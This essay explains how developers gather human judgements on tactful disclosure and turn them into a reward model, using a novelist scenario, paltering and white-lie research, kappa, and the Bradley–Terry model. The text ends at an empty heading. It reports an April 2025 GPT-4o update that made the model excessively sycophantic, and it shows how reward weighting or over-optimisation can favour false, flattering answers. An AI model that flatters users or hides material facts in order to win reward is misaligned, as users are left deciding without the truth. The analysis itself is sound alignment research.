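# Collecting human judgements on tactful disclosure: comparisons, rankings, ratings, rewrites and written reasons

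## What is being judged, and how judgements become a reward

Tactful disclosure means telling someone an unwelcome truth in a way that takes account of their feelings. Doctors, editors and line managers do it at work, and AI assistants now do it when a user asks for an honest opinion of a business plan or a poem. Developers shape how an assistant does this partly by collecting human judgements. People called raters judge several possible answers to the same message, known as candidate responses. The developer then uses these judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge answers they have never seen.

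In the five common formats, raters compare two responses, rank several, score each one on a scale, rewrite a response, or explain a judgement in their own words. The formats differ in cost, how consistent the results are, and what a reward model can learn from them. Most of the research on them concerns general assistant requests, translation, sentiment labelling and writing, so applying it to how unwelcome truths are told takes some inference.

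### The novel scenario

A user has spent two years on her first novel and will send it to literary agents tomorrow. She gives the assistant the manuscript and asks whether it is ready. The prose is good and the opening is strong, but the middle third has no plot. The missing plot is the material fact, the information that would change what she believes or does. Here are six candidate responses.

- **A.** "No. The middle third has no plot, and agents will stop reading there."
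- **B.** "I'd hold off sending it tomorrow. The middle third has no plot yet: nothing the characters do there changes anything. You can fix that, and a good first step is to write down what your heroine wants in each of those chapters."
- **C.** "Your dialogue is sharp, the opening is gripping and the narrator's voice never slips. The last chapter moved me. The middle third does lack a plot, so look at that before you send it."
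- **D.** "Your dialogue is sharp, the opening is gripping and the narrator's voice never slips. The care you've put into this shows."
- **E.** "Readiness is hard to judge, and agents vary a lot in what they want. Some writers like to take one more look before sending. It depends what you feel comfortable with."
- **F.** "Yes, it's ready. Send it tomorrow, and congratulations!"

Almost everyone would rank B above A, since B contains the same fact and is more useful to her. C, D and E are harder to rank, and it helps to have exact words for what each does.

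### Omission, framing, selective emphasis and the white lie

Omission means leaving out the material fact, as D and E both do. Philosophers have long disputed whether that deceives her. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes is false, so nobody can lie by saying nothing. Deception doesn't require a statement, but some philosophers hold that keeping a person ignorant of a fact differs from deceiving her, because ignorance is not a false belief. *Lying and Deception*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Thomas Carson, reports that he, however, thinks withholding can be deception when the other person clearly expects to be told. His example is a tax adviser who never mentions an exemption her client could claim. The reviewer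 doubts that the adviser must *intend* her client's false belief. The novelist's case seems easier to call deception than the client's, since she asked outright.

D also does something more active than staying silent. Every sentence in it is true, and together they will probably leave her thinking the book is ready. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering: the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. They studied negotiators, and found that people who paltered dwelt on the truth of their words while the people they misled dwelt on having been misled. The misled side judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question. Negotiators palter for gain and D's motive is kindness, so the result may carry over only in part. (Other papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, have come under question over their data.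 On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors state who collected what, three of the four say she collected data only for the second pilot study, and the fourth does not know.)

Framing is broader. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do. He illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. A and B also differ in framing. Both contain the material fact, but A presents it as a verdict on the book, while B presents it as a problem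 to fix and gives a first step.

Selective emphasis is framing that gives some true points more room or a better position than others. C gives the strengths four clauses and the fault one, at the end. D leaves the fault out entirely, so selective emphasis has become omission. Entman adds that readers can overlook an idea that fits badly with what they already have in mind, even when a text stresses it. A writer hoping for a yes could therefore overlook the fault in C and take the answer to be yes.

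A white lie is a false statement told to spare someone's feelings. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models understand white lies, separates altruistic ones, told purely for the other person's benefit, from those that also benefit the liar. It lists "confidence enhancement" as a class of altruistic white lie, and F could pass for an example. In the Stanford entry, though, white lies must also be harmless, like a husband's "yes" about a dress his wife has already bought. F has the motive of a white lie, but the stakes are higher because it may lead the novelist to waste her first approach to every agent on her list.

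So people of good judgement can share all these definitions and still disagree. They may disagree about whether she will take in the fault from C. They may also disagree about D, because someone who thinks she was asking for encouragement the night before will judge it differently from someone who thinks she was asking for an assessment. People disagree about E because one rater sees "take one more look" as a tactful warning that leaves her free to ask more, while another sees it as an evasion that she cannot act on without knowing where to look.

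### When people think deception is ethical

The disagreement over D, E and F reflects a moral question about whether kindness can ever justify keeping the truth from someone. Emma Levine, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, has studied what ordinary people think about it. Studying people's views is narrower than asking what is right, but those views are close to what a developer gets from raters.

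Her answer, in *Community standards of deception*, is that people find deception ethical when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. Harm is unnecessary when the truth will hurt now and has little value later, because the person cannot learn from it or act on it. Chicago Booth Review's *Eight ways lying seen as moral* describes one of her studies, in which a manager has a list of coming layoffs and an employee on the list asks for news on a Friday. Just under 23 per cent of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie. When they learned that the employee was getting married the next day, 52 per cent did. Participants took much the same view whether they imagined being the speaker, the person deceived or an onlooker. One of them explained that if she asked friends whether she looked all right, she would want the truth at home, where she could still change, but would rather they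 lied at the bar.

Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, measured how the two factors combine. When the truth would hurt at once and had no lasting use, 66.7 per cent of participants thought lying was more ethical. When it would hurt at once but was useful, 89.1 per cent preferred the truth. When it would hurt little, 94.0 per cent preferred the truth if it was useful and 81.0 per cent if it was not.

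The novel scenario seems to belong with the painful but useful truths, because the writer set tomorrow's date herself and can wait. A rater who takes the date as fixed will see something more like the friend at the bar, and may therefore defend D or even F. Had she sent the book yesterday, the case for kindness would be stronger but not overwhelming, since she could still revise before approaching more agents. The word "tomorrow" could plausibly affect the judgements as much as the wording of the responses does. Another of Levine's eight standards could also matter, because people are readier to accept lies about subjective matters and some raters will regard any verdict on a novel as taste. These studies mostly compare lying with telling the truth, so they bear directly on F and only by extension on D and E, which contain nothing false.

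The case for kindness is that telling the truth has a purpose, and when the truth can only hurt, insisting on it serves the speaker's conscience more than the listener. People often reward kind liars. In *Are liars ethical* (2014), Levine and Schweitzer found that participants judged people who told lies meant to help others to be more moral than people who told the truth.

Only some of the arguments that kindness cannot justify withholding depend on a rule against all lying. Kant defended an absolute ban, while W. D. Ross held that there is a moral presumption against lying, which other duties can outweigh. Carson argues that lying harms people because they cannot pursue their own ends well if they act on false beliefs. That fits the novelist closely, because she asked in order to make a decision, and D and F leave her to make it without the information she needs. Others object that deceiving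 an adult for her own good takes a choice away from her even when it turns out well.

There is also the practical objection that speakers are poor judges of when the truth will do harm. I think this objection matters most for anyone designing a dataset.

 

UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports experiments, including one on giving negative feedback to someone close, in which people underestimated how pleasant honesty would be and how much closer it would bring them. Raters who picture the novelist's face on reading B may make the same mistake. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, take a middle position. They credit honest feedback with stronger relationships and personal growth, especially when the speaker delivers it in a way the other person can take in, but they still see a use for kind lies when the truth would hurt without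 doing any good. Levine says that a lie which protects someone can raise their trust in the liar's goodwill, but that every lie lowers their trust in what the liar says.

Jensen and colleagues found that people who approve of kind lies in particular cases still prefer a speaker who tells the truth without first checking whether it will hurt. Their explanation is that people care more about avoiding harmful lies than about allowing helpful ones, and a speaker who stops to check might misjudge or give in to temptation. These experiments were about people talking to people, but if the pattern holds for assistants, a rater could prefer D in the case in front of her and still not want an assistant that answers everyone that way. A reward model learns from her verdicts on single cases, and training turns them into general behaviour.

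### From judgements to a reward

A reward model takes a user's message and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would approve of that response. It is usually a language model altered to output a score instead of text. The developer trains it, using a formula that turns comparisons into scores, until responses that raters preferred score higher than those they rejected.

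*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, the developer collects human preferences and trains the reward model on them. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score applies to the whole response, so a high score for C doesn't show whether the praise or the sentence about the plot raised it.

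Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real objective, and warns of over-optimisation, where training keeps raising the score after it has stopped tracking what people wanted. He also stresses how much of this training concerns style. In his example, a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow gets either a brisk reply or a warm one. Both tell the user to practise a little and get some rest, so the warm reply leaves out no advice. The novelist's case is harder because D and F are warmer than A partly because they leave out the bad news. A reward model trained mostly on cases like the presentation could learn that warmth is good and have little reason to learn when that warmth depends on omitting a fact.

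The single score has to combine candour and kindness, so it sets how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Suppose each response has a candour score and a kindness score out of 10, and the reward is λ × kindness + (1 − λ) × candour, where λ is the weight on kindness.

| Response | Candour | Kindness | Reward at λ = 0.2 | Reward at λ = 0.6 | Reward at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
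| B, careful, with a next step | 9 | 7 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| C, strengths, then the fault | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| D, strengths only | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| E, hedges | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| F, "it's ready" | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

At λ = 0.9 the false answer wins. The middle column is more worrying in practice, because F now beats A while B still comes first, so a developer who checked only the top response would see nothing wrong. Training can only compare the responses that the language model writes, and if on some occasion those resemble A and F, the model will learn to prefer the false one. With these numbers, the switch between A and F comes at λ ≈ 0.53. That figure results from which scenarios the developer included and who judged them, not from any rater's choice or any written instruction. If half the raters put candour first and half put kindness first, the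 model may settle on a compromise that neither half would defend.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, estimated a weight of this kind from models' behaviour. Their models played a tour guide advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. A true statement earned +1 for honesty and a false one −1, while helpfulness measured how much the statement improved the tourist's choice. If spots were really worth 1 point, "spots are +2" was false but helpful. Training on human feedback improved both honesty and helpfulness in the two pairs of models they tested before and after it, so such training need not trade one for the other. However, asking models to reason step by step often made them more helpful and less honest. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and helpfulness here means better decisions, not kindness.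 The honesty measure also has a gap that matters for disclosure. It rates D as honest as B, since every statement in D is true, and only the helpfulness term would count against D.

A developer can state the trade-off it wants and still train its models to make a different one. In early 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, the company wanted its models to act like "a firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, recounts that an update that April made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though the spec prohibits sycophancy. In its explanation, OpenAI mentioned changes meant to make better use of user feedback. The update had favoured validating responses, which affirm a user's claim, choice or self-image whether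 or not the facts warrant it. D and F are both validating responses.

### Agreement, kappa and split-half reliability

Dataset builders usually defend their judgements by showing that raters agree. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

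Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two raters each mark whether 100 responses tell the user what she needs to know, they might both say yes to 70, both say no to 10, and split on the other 20, ten in each direction. They agree 80 per cent of the time. But each says yes to 80 responses in all, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If they instead both say yes to 40 and both say no to 40, and again split evenly on 20, raw agreement is still 80 per cent, but chance agreement falls to 50 per cent and kappa rises to 0.60. Because kappa depends on how lopsided the answers are, a dataset in which nearly every response is acceptable can have a low kappa even when its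 raters are careful.

Split-half reliability applies to scores that combine many judgements. The analyst divides the judgements at random into two halves, computes every response's score separately in each, and correlates the two sets of scores. Say ten raters score responses A to F from 1 to 7, and the average scores in two groups of five come out like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
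| First five raters | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Other five raters | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The correlation between the two halves is 0.91. Each half contains only five raters, so the scores from all ten should be more reliable, and the standard adjustment, 2r / (1 + r), gives a reliability of about 0.95. Analysts normally repeat the split many times and average the results, because a single split can overstate reliability by chance.

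By the usual standards that is excellent, and both groups put D first. This could easily happen if the raters saw the novelist's question and the six responses but never read the manuscript. D would look warm and specific, and A would look rude and possibly untrue. Liu, Pretty and colleagues give the characters in their white-lie conversations different knowledge, and the character they call the target hears only the lie. A rater who does not know about the middle third is in nearly the same position as the target. Ten such raters will agree closely because they all lack the information needed to notice the omission.

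Reliability is whether the judgements would come out the same again, and validity is whether they measure what the developer meant to measure. One can improve while the other gets worse. If five of the ten raters learned that the middle third has no plot, their scores for D would probably drop, and the correlation between mixed groups could fall even though the data would be better. Low agreement may come from carelessness, from raters knowing different things, or from a real difference over whether D is a kindness, and kappa does not distinguish these causes. Some disagreement is likely even among well-informed raters. Le and Chopik cite research in which friends showed little agreement about which of them were honest.

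## Preparing the scenarios, the candidate responses and the instructions

Ten raters who have never read the manuscript will agree on D, and a different judgement format won't help them. What a reward model can learn about disclosure depends first on the scenarios a developer writes, the responses raters see and the question they answer.

### Recording what is true

A developer first writes down what is true in the scenario, separately from anything the assistant will say about it. In the scenarios used in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), someone bakes a cake and asks a speaker who knows about baking how it tasted. The scenario gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars, and a person or a model then picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases. Because the rating is recorded, the developer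 can tell that "amazing" is a false answer about a one-star cake, even if it sounds kind.

Liu and colleagues split each white lie in their benchmark into the truth, the false statement and the real reason for telling it. They wrote these parts by hand, then had a model turn them into conversations. They also varied how firmly a conversation establishes the truth. If the lie is "I have a reservation tonight", the conversation may show that there is no reservation, or only that the speaker hasn't decided what to do tonight, or nothing on the subject.

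The same variation matters for the novelist. If two editors have read the book and both found no plot in the middle third, A's flat "no" has good support. If one reader lost interest around page 150, A's "no" goes beyond the evidence, and E's hedging looks more accurate than evasive. The record should therefore include the material fact, the evidence for it and who knows it. Some scenarios should contain no bad news, because if every novel in the dataset has a flawed middle, a reward model can score well by favouring any response that finds fault.

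### Varying the situation

Levine's work suggests that people's views of kind lies depend on how much the truth would hurt and what the listener could do with it. A developer can vary these features of a scenario by changing one sentence at a time.

| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | She has left her job to write | She writes for fun at weekends |
| What she asked | "Is it ready?" | "Wish me luck!" |
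| Whether she can act | She sends it tomorrow | She sent it last week and cannot withdraw it |
| Fragility | She takes criticism in her stride | Criticism stops her writing for months |

How fragile someone seems has a large effect on what people tell them. In *I Like the Food You Made!*, Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues (2022) showed 455 people in the United States a photograph of a failed dish and asked them to choose between telling the cook that it looked nice and that it did not. When the cook wanted to improve, 36 per cent chose the false compliment if the cook handled failure well, and 59 per cent if the cook handled it badly. For cooks with no wish to improve, the figures were 40 and 50 per cent. Fragile cooks who wanted to improve therefore received the most false praise, although the researchers had expected it to go to fragile cooks who did not care about cooking. The novelist may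 well be like the cooks who received the most, in that she could use an honest answer but would find it hard to hear. If a scenario leaves out how fragile she is, each rater has to guess, and some of their disagreement will come from their different guesses.

The stakes are harder to vary without changing something else. *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) asked 721 people to imagine either having a problem at work or noticing it in a colleague. The problems ranged from sweat stains on a shirt to repeated errors in reports. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who imagined having the problem wanted to hear about it almost equally whether it was minor (7.78) or more serious (7.55). Those who imagined noticing it guessed 6.97 for minor problems and only 5.34 for serious ones. But participants also considered the serious problems more the person's own fault and a little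 harder to fix, so blame may explain part of that drop. In the novel scenario, it is safer to vary what she stands to gain or lose from the book and keep its fault the same.

All the problems in that study were fixable, worth knowing about and unknown to the person who had them. A reward model trained only on such cases would learn that people nearly always want to be told, while one trained only on cases like the friend already at the bar would learn that they almost never do.

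Crossing all four features gives sixteen versions of one story, and six responses to each make 96 texts to judge. A developer can halve this number by choosing eight versions in which every pair of settings still appears equally often, but some combined effects then become impossible to separate. For example, if fragility matters more when she can still act, the data will look the same as if stakes mattered more when she asked directly. This limitation matters because the cooking study found a combined effect of this sort.

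### Why coverage comes first

Raters can only choose among the responses they are given. If every candidate response is a version of E, a rater who wanted B will pick the least evasive hedge, and the reward model will learn fine distinctions between hedges. Collecting more judgements or switching from comparisons to rankings or ratings won't change that, but asking raters to rewrite a response can get around the problem.

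This can happen by accident, because developers usually get candidate responses by sampling a model several times, and models tend to repeat themselves. The most thorough evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta. It covers cultural values along two dimensions and did not measure honesty. The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

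The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or with being more productive. Every request came with four answers: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and a Llama model's default answer. In all five countries, people's preferences centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction.

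The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. Nearly all the English answers were secular-rational and self-expressive, but only 41 per cent of people's preferences fell in that range. That figure excludes cases where someone chose the default answer, which happened 61 per cent of the time in the United States and 35 per cent in India. When those cases were included, preferences leaned towards self-expression but were still evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational.

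When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30 per cent contained one that expressed survival values. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help. Asking a single model to write all four answers together, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values", raised coverage to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values, even though the instruction named no particular values. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one answer of a given kind makes another of the same kind less likely in the same set.

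They also tested what models could learn from each kind of set. They took the prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and made three versions with different candidate answers. GPT-4o then acted as a rater with one fixed preference, such as always picking the more traditional answer. The researchers trained Llama models on its choices and measured how often the trained model's answers expressed that value more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50 per cent means that training had no effect. These figures are for the larger of two models, trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model directly on chosen and rejected answers.

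| Value the simulated rater wanted | One model, sampled independently | 21 models, sampled independently | One model, varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

The simulated rater applied the same preference every time, so inconsistent human judgement cannot explain the weak results in the first two columns. Drawing on 21 models barely helped, because they all gave much the same kind of answer. Deliberate variety helped more, but not in every case. When the researchers only showed the smaller model ten examples of a preference for survival values, it did slightly worse with varied answers than with answers from the 21 models. GPT-4o both supplied the choices and judged the final results, and none of the runs trained a separate reward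 model. The reasoning should still apply to reward models, since they cannot learn a preference that no comparison reveals.

It is unclear whether models' answers to the novelist cluster as tightly, but the developer can check by sampling twenty answers and counting how many mention the plot. If few do, the developer can ask for different answers that state the fault, soften it, leave it out and deny it. Someone should edit the results, because Murthy and colleagues found that models shifted further than people did when told to be informative or kind. A model told to be kind may gush, and raters may then reject its answer for gushing when the developer thinks they rejected it for leaving out the fault.

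Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The first turn of each conversation offers three deliberately varied answers and one default, and later turns offer four varied ones. At least ten people compared the same set of answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides over them. The prepared prompts leave a gap on disclosure, because the researchers told the model that wrote them to avoid physical, mental and emotional health. Raters also wrote their own prompts, which may fill some of that gap.

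### Separating content from tone

A set of responses can include every strategy and still be hard to interpret. Most people prefer B to A, but B is 42 words long and A is 13, and B also offers a first step. A reward model trained on that pair could learn to score responses higher for length, advice or gentleness. The cooking study is also hard to interpret, because its participants could only tell a pleasant lie or a flat truth. In the cake scenarios, which offered eight phrases, people who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to choose indirect ones, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". Some of the 59 per cent who praised the fragile cook's dish might have chosen an indirect phrase if they had been offered one.

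The remedy is to write each content in each tone and hold the length constant. All four of these responses have 14 words.

| | Brisk | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| States the fault | "Don't send it tomorrow. The opening works, but the middle third has no plot." | "I loved your opening. Hold off tomorrow, though: the middle third has no plot." |
| Omits the fault | "Sending it tomorrow is your decision. The opening works, and so does the dialogue." | "I loved your opening, and the dialogue is a joy. Tomorrow is your decision." |

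Suppose warmth adds *w* to a rater's liking for a response and stating the fault adds *f*. If she prefers a warm response that omits the fault to a brisk one that states it, that shows only that *w* is greater than *f*. She might value disclosure highly and warmth even more, or she might dislike disclosure. Comparing the two warm responses shows whether *f* is positive, and comparing the two that state the fault shows whether *w* is. With all four combinations of warm or brisk and stating or omitting the fault, a developer can also check whether warmth adds more when the response states the fault.

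The control is never perfect. Here, praise for the dialogue replaces the mention of the fault, so the responses that omit the fault contain slightly more praise. Using several wordings for each cell makes it less likely that a single phrase determines the result.

### Whose position the rater takes

A developer can ask the rater to imagine being the novelist, being the person who has to answer her, or looking on. Across all ten of their workplace problems, Abi-Esber and colleagues found that recipients put their wish to be told at 7.66, while potential speakers guessed 6.16. When other participants recalled real incidents, the figures were 7.28 and 5.43. In the workplace scenarios, speakers overestimated how uncomfortable the recipient would feel, but underestimating how useful the information would be accounted for much more of the gap. Recipients might have been flattering themselves about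 how well they would take criticism. However, in later experiments their appreciation after getting feedback did not differ significantly from what they had expected. (Francesca Gino is a co-author of this paper too. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #5*, the other three state that she neither collected nor analysed the data and that their own audit found nothing that would change the results.)

Trainee doctors in *Understanding Perceptions of the Postsimulation Debriefing Learning Environment in Paediatric Trainees* said they were reluctant to criticise colleagues for fear of upsetting them, but wanted more constructive criticism themselves.

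Telling raters to put themselves in the recipient's place only partly solves this. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers report that taking the recipient's perspective made speakers more accurate but did not entirely close the gap. Imagining that someone else would give the feedback had a similar effect.

An onlooker's judgement may be closer to the recipient's than a speaker's is. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, Cantarero and Białek (2025) asked people to choose who should give feedback on a dish, and found no significant difference between choosing for themselves and choosing for an unspecified other person. Nobody in that study had to deliver the bad news, which may be why the gap disappeared, although the two studies also differ in other ways. According to Levine, as reported by Chicago Booth Review, research often finds that speakers accept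 lies that the people they deceive would reject, but the two sides largely agree when the truth would cause unnecessary harm. The choice of role therefore probably matters most when the truth is useful, as it is for the novelist.

A developer could avoid the guesswork by recruiting writers to submit their own drafts and judge the responses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people in their survey judged answers to other people's requests and might have applied different criteria to answers to their own. The recruited writers would know how it feels to read B, but unlike an informed onlooker, they would not know what D had left out.

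### Whether the rater knows the material fact

Here is how D might fare against B with 100 raters in each row. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the raters see | Choose B | Choose D |
|---|---|---|
| The novelist's question and both responses | 35 | 65 |
| The same, plus a note that two editors found no plot in the middle third | 80 | 20 |

The informed raters judge D roughly as the novelist might after the rejections arrive. A developer needs that kind of judgement to build an assistant that people are still glad they consulted a month later.

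The reward model needs the note too. Suppose another scenario has the same question and the same response D, but the novel is ready. Informed raters will choose D in that scenario, although they choose B in this one. If the reward model's input contains only the question and the response, its training data will show the same text winning once and losing once, and it can do no better than give D an intermediate score. If the input also includes the manuscript or the note, the model can learn that D is good when its praise leaves out nothing important. The developer can supply the note during training because it is already in the scenario record.

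A drawback of showing raters the fact is that a prominent note about the plot reveals what the test is about. Raters may then mark down any response that softens the fault, even one the novelist would have fully understood. To check for this, one group can judge with the note and another without it. A response that does well only in the group without the note probably appealed to those raters because they didn't know about the fault.

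### What the question asks

Raters can choose a different response depending on whether they are asked "Which would you want?", "Which is better for this person?" or "Which is more honest?" Cantarero and Białek had 296 people rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, characters who gave feedback on two bad dishes, one by a cook who took criticism well and one by a cook who took it badly. One character falsely praised both dishes, and another told both cooks the truth.

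| What people rated | Always praised | Always told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character (average of four scales) | 5.21 | 4.77 |
| Good rather than bad (one of those four) | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthy | 3.70 | 5.53 |

The liar was rated higher on moral character, probably because two of the four scales, merciless to empathetic and violent to peaceful, favour gentleness. There was no significant difference on "good" alone, and the honest character was rated much higher on trust. In a second study, 584 people chose which character should give the feedback. The honest one was the most popular choice whether people were choosing for themselves (58.9 per cent), for an unspecified other person (64.4 per cent) or for someone who struggles with criticism (52.3 per cent). The liar's share was 12.4 per cent for the unspecified person and 22.3 per cent for the person who struggles with criticism.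 Both studies used a single cooking scenario and hypothetical choices, so the percentages may not apply to novels or to assistants, but they show how much results can depend on the wording.

The instructions for Community Alignment told raters to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. That suits a dataset meant to record how people's tastes differ. But the same instruction would let a rater who enjoys blunt criticism choose A without considering how the novelist would take it. Asking "Which is better for this person?" corrects for that, but raters must then guess what another person can bear.

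If raters are asked "Which is more honest?", they may disagree about whether paltering, as in D, counts as honest. A more precise question is "After reading this, would she know that the middle third has no plot?" An informed rater can answer it without deciding what honesty means, and the developer can ask separately how kind the response is.

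## Comparing responses two at a time

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads the novelist's message and two of the six candidate responses, then picks the one that better fits the developer's question. Software shows the pair in random order, so that any habit of choosing the first response evens out over many votes. The developer stores the choice with the scenario record, the rater's identity and the time taken. Raters only have to decide which response is better, not how good each one is. The votes therefore contain only wins and losses, but a reward model has to output a number for each response.

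### Turning votes into rewards

The standard conversion is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive strength *s*, and suppose that the chance of B beating F equals B's share of their combined strength:

P(B beats F) = s(B) / (s(B) + s(F))

If B has strength 4 and F has strength 1, B wins 80 per cent of the time. Rewards can be negative, so the model writes each strength as *e* raised to the power of the reward *r*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by B's strength then leaves only the gap between the two rewards:

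P(B beats F) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(F))) = σ(r(B) − r(F))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Running the formula backwards gives the gap from the votes. If B wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The votes determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged. A high reward for D therefore means that people preferred D to the other responses on offer, but it may not be a good answer.

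The model also assumes that gaps in reward add up. If B beats A 70 per cent of the time and A beats F 70 per cent of the time, the gap between B and F is twice 0.85, so B should beat F 84 per cent of the time. Real raters can break this rule when they judge different pairs on different grounds. They might prefer D to A because it is kinder, A to E because it at least answers her, and E to D because it hints at another look. If each of these wins comes at 70 per cent, the model fits best when all three responses have the same reward.

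To train a reward model, the developer turns the formula into a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small. For a message *x*, a chosen response *y₁* and a rejected response *y₂*, it is:

Loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

With no gap between B and F, the loss on every vote is 0.69. With a gap of 0.85 in B's favour, the loss is 0.36 on a vote for B and 1.20 on a vote for F. If 70 votes in 100 go to B, the average loss is 0.61, and no other gap gives a lower one. A gap of 2 would raise the average to 0.73, which is worse than no gap at all, because the loss on the 30 votes for F becomes so large. When B wins every vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training needs some other limit to stop the gap from growing.

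Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once. The reward model therefore has to estimate the size of the gap between two responses by generalising from similar pairs in other scenarios, so votes about a nervous presenter can affect how it scores answers to a novelist.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Six responses make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. With a hundred scenarios and ten raters for each pair, that comes to 15,000 judgements. A developer can pay for all of them, draw pairs at random until the budget is spent, or choose each new pair based on the results so far.

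In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared these approaches in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden true values, simulated noisy votes between them, and measured how closely each method's scores tracked the true values. The usual method draws random pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model. Borda–Copeland compares all 4,950 possible pairs and scores each item by its number of wins. Their own method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs whose result is hard to predict. It measures this unpredictability by multiplying the two items' chances of winning, which gives 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 when one item wins 95 per cent of the time.

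Swiss InfoGain did best when raters compared relatively few pairs. It needed fewer than 2,500 pairs on average, and Borda–Copeland clearly beat it only with more than 15,000. Borda–Copeland did best with larger numbers of pairs, and the usual method needed about 20,000 to match it. However, Swiss InfoGain makes raters wait between rounds while the software works out new pairs, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

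These results probably matter less for disclosure than they appear to. The simulation had one list of 100 items, but a disclosure dataset has many separate lists of about six, and raters don't compare an answer to the novelist with an answer to someone else. An adaptive method can save few comparisons on a list of six. Each simulated item also had a single true value. In a disclosure dataset, if half the raters prefer B and half prefer D, their votes will stay nearly even however many the developer collects, and an adaptive method could waste many of its comparisons on that pair.

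It matters more that the dataset contains the right kinds of pair. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that when a user states a false belief, only mixed pairs, which set a response that agrees with the belief against one that corrects it, can shift reward from one group to the other. The same should apply to stating or omitting a material fact. A, B and C state it and D, E and F don't, so nine of the fifteen pairs are mixed. If pairs were drawn at random, about 40 per cent of the votes would go to the other six. Collecting votes on only the nine mixed pairs would still connect all the responses, since the rewards for A and B, for example, could be compared through their results against D, E and F.

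### Ties and divided raters

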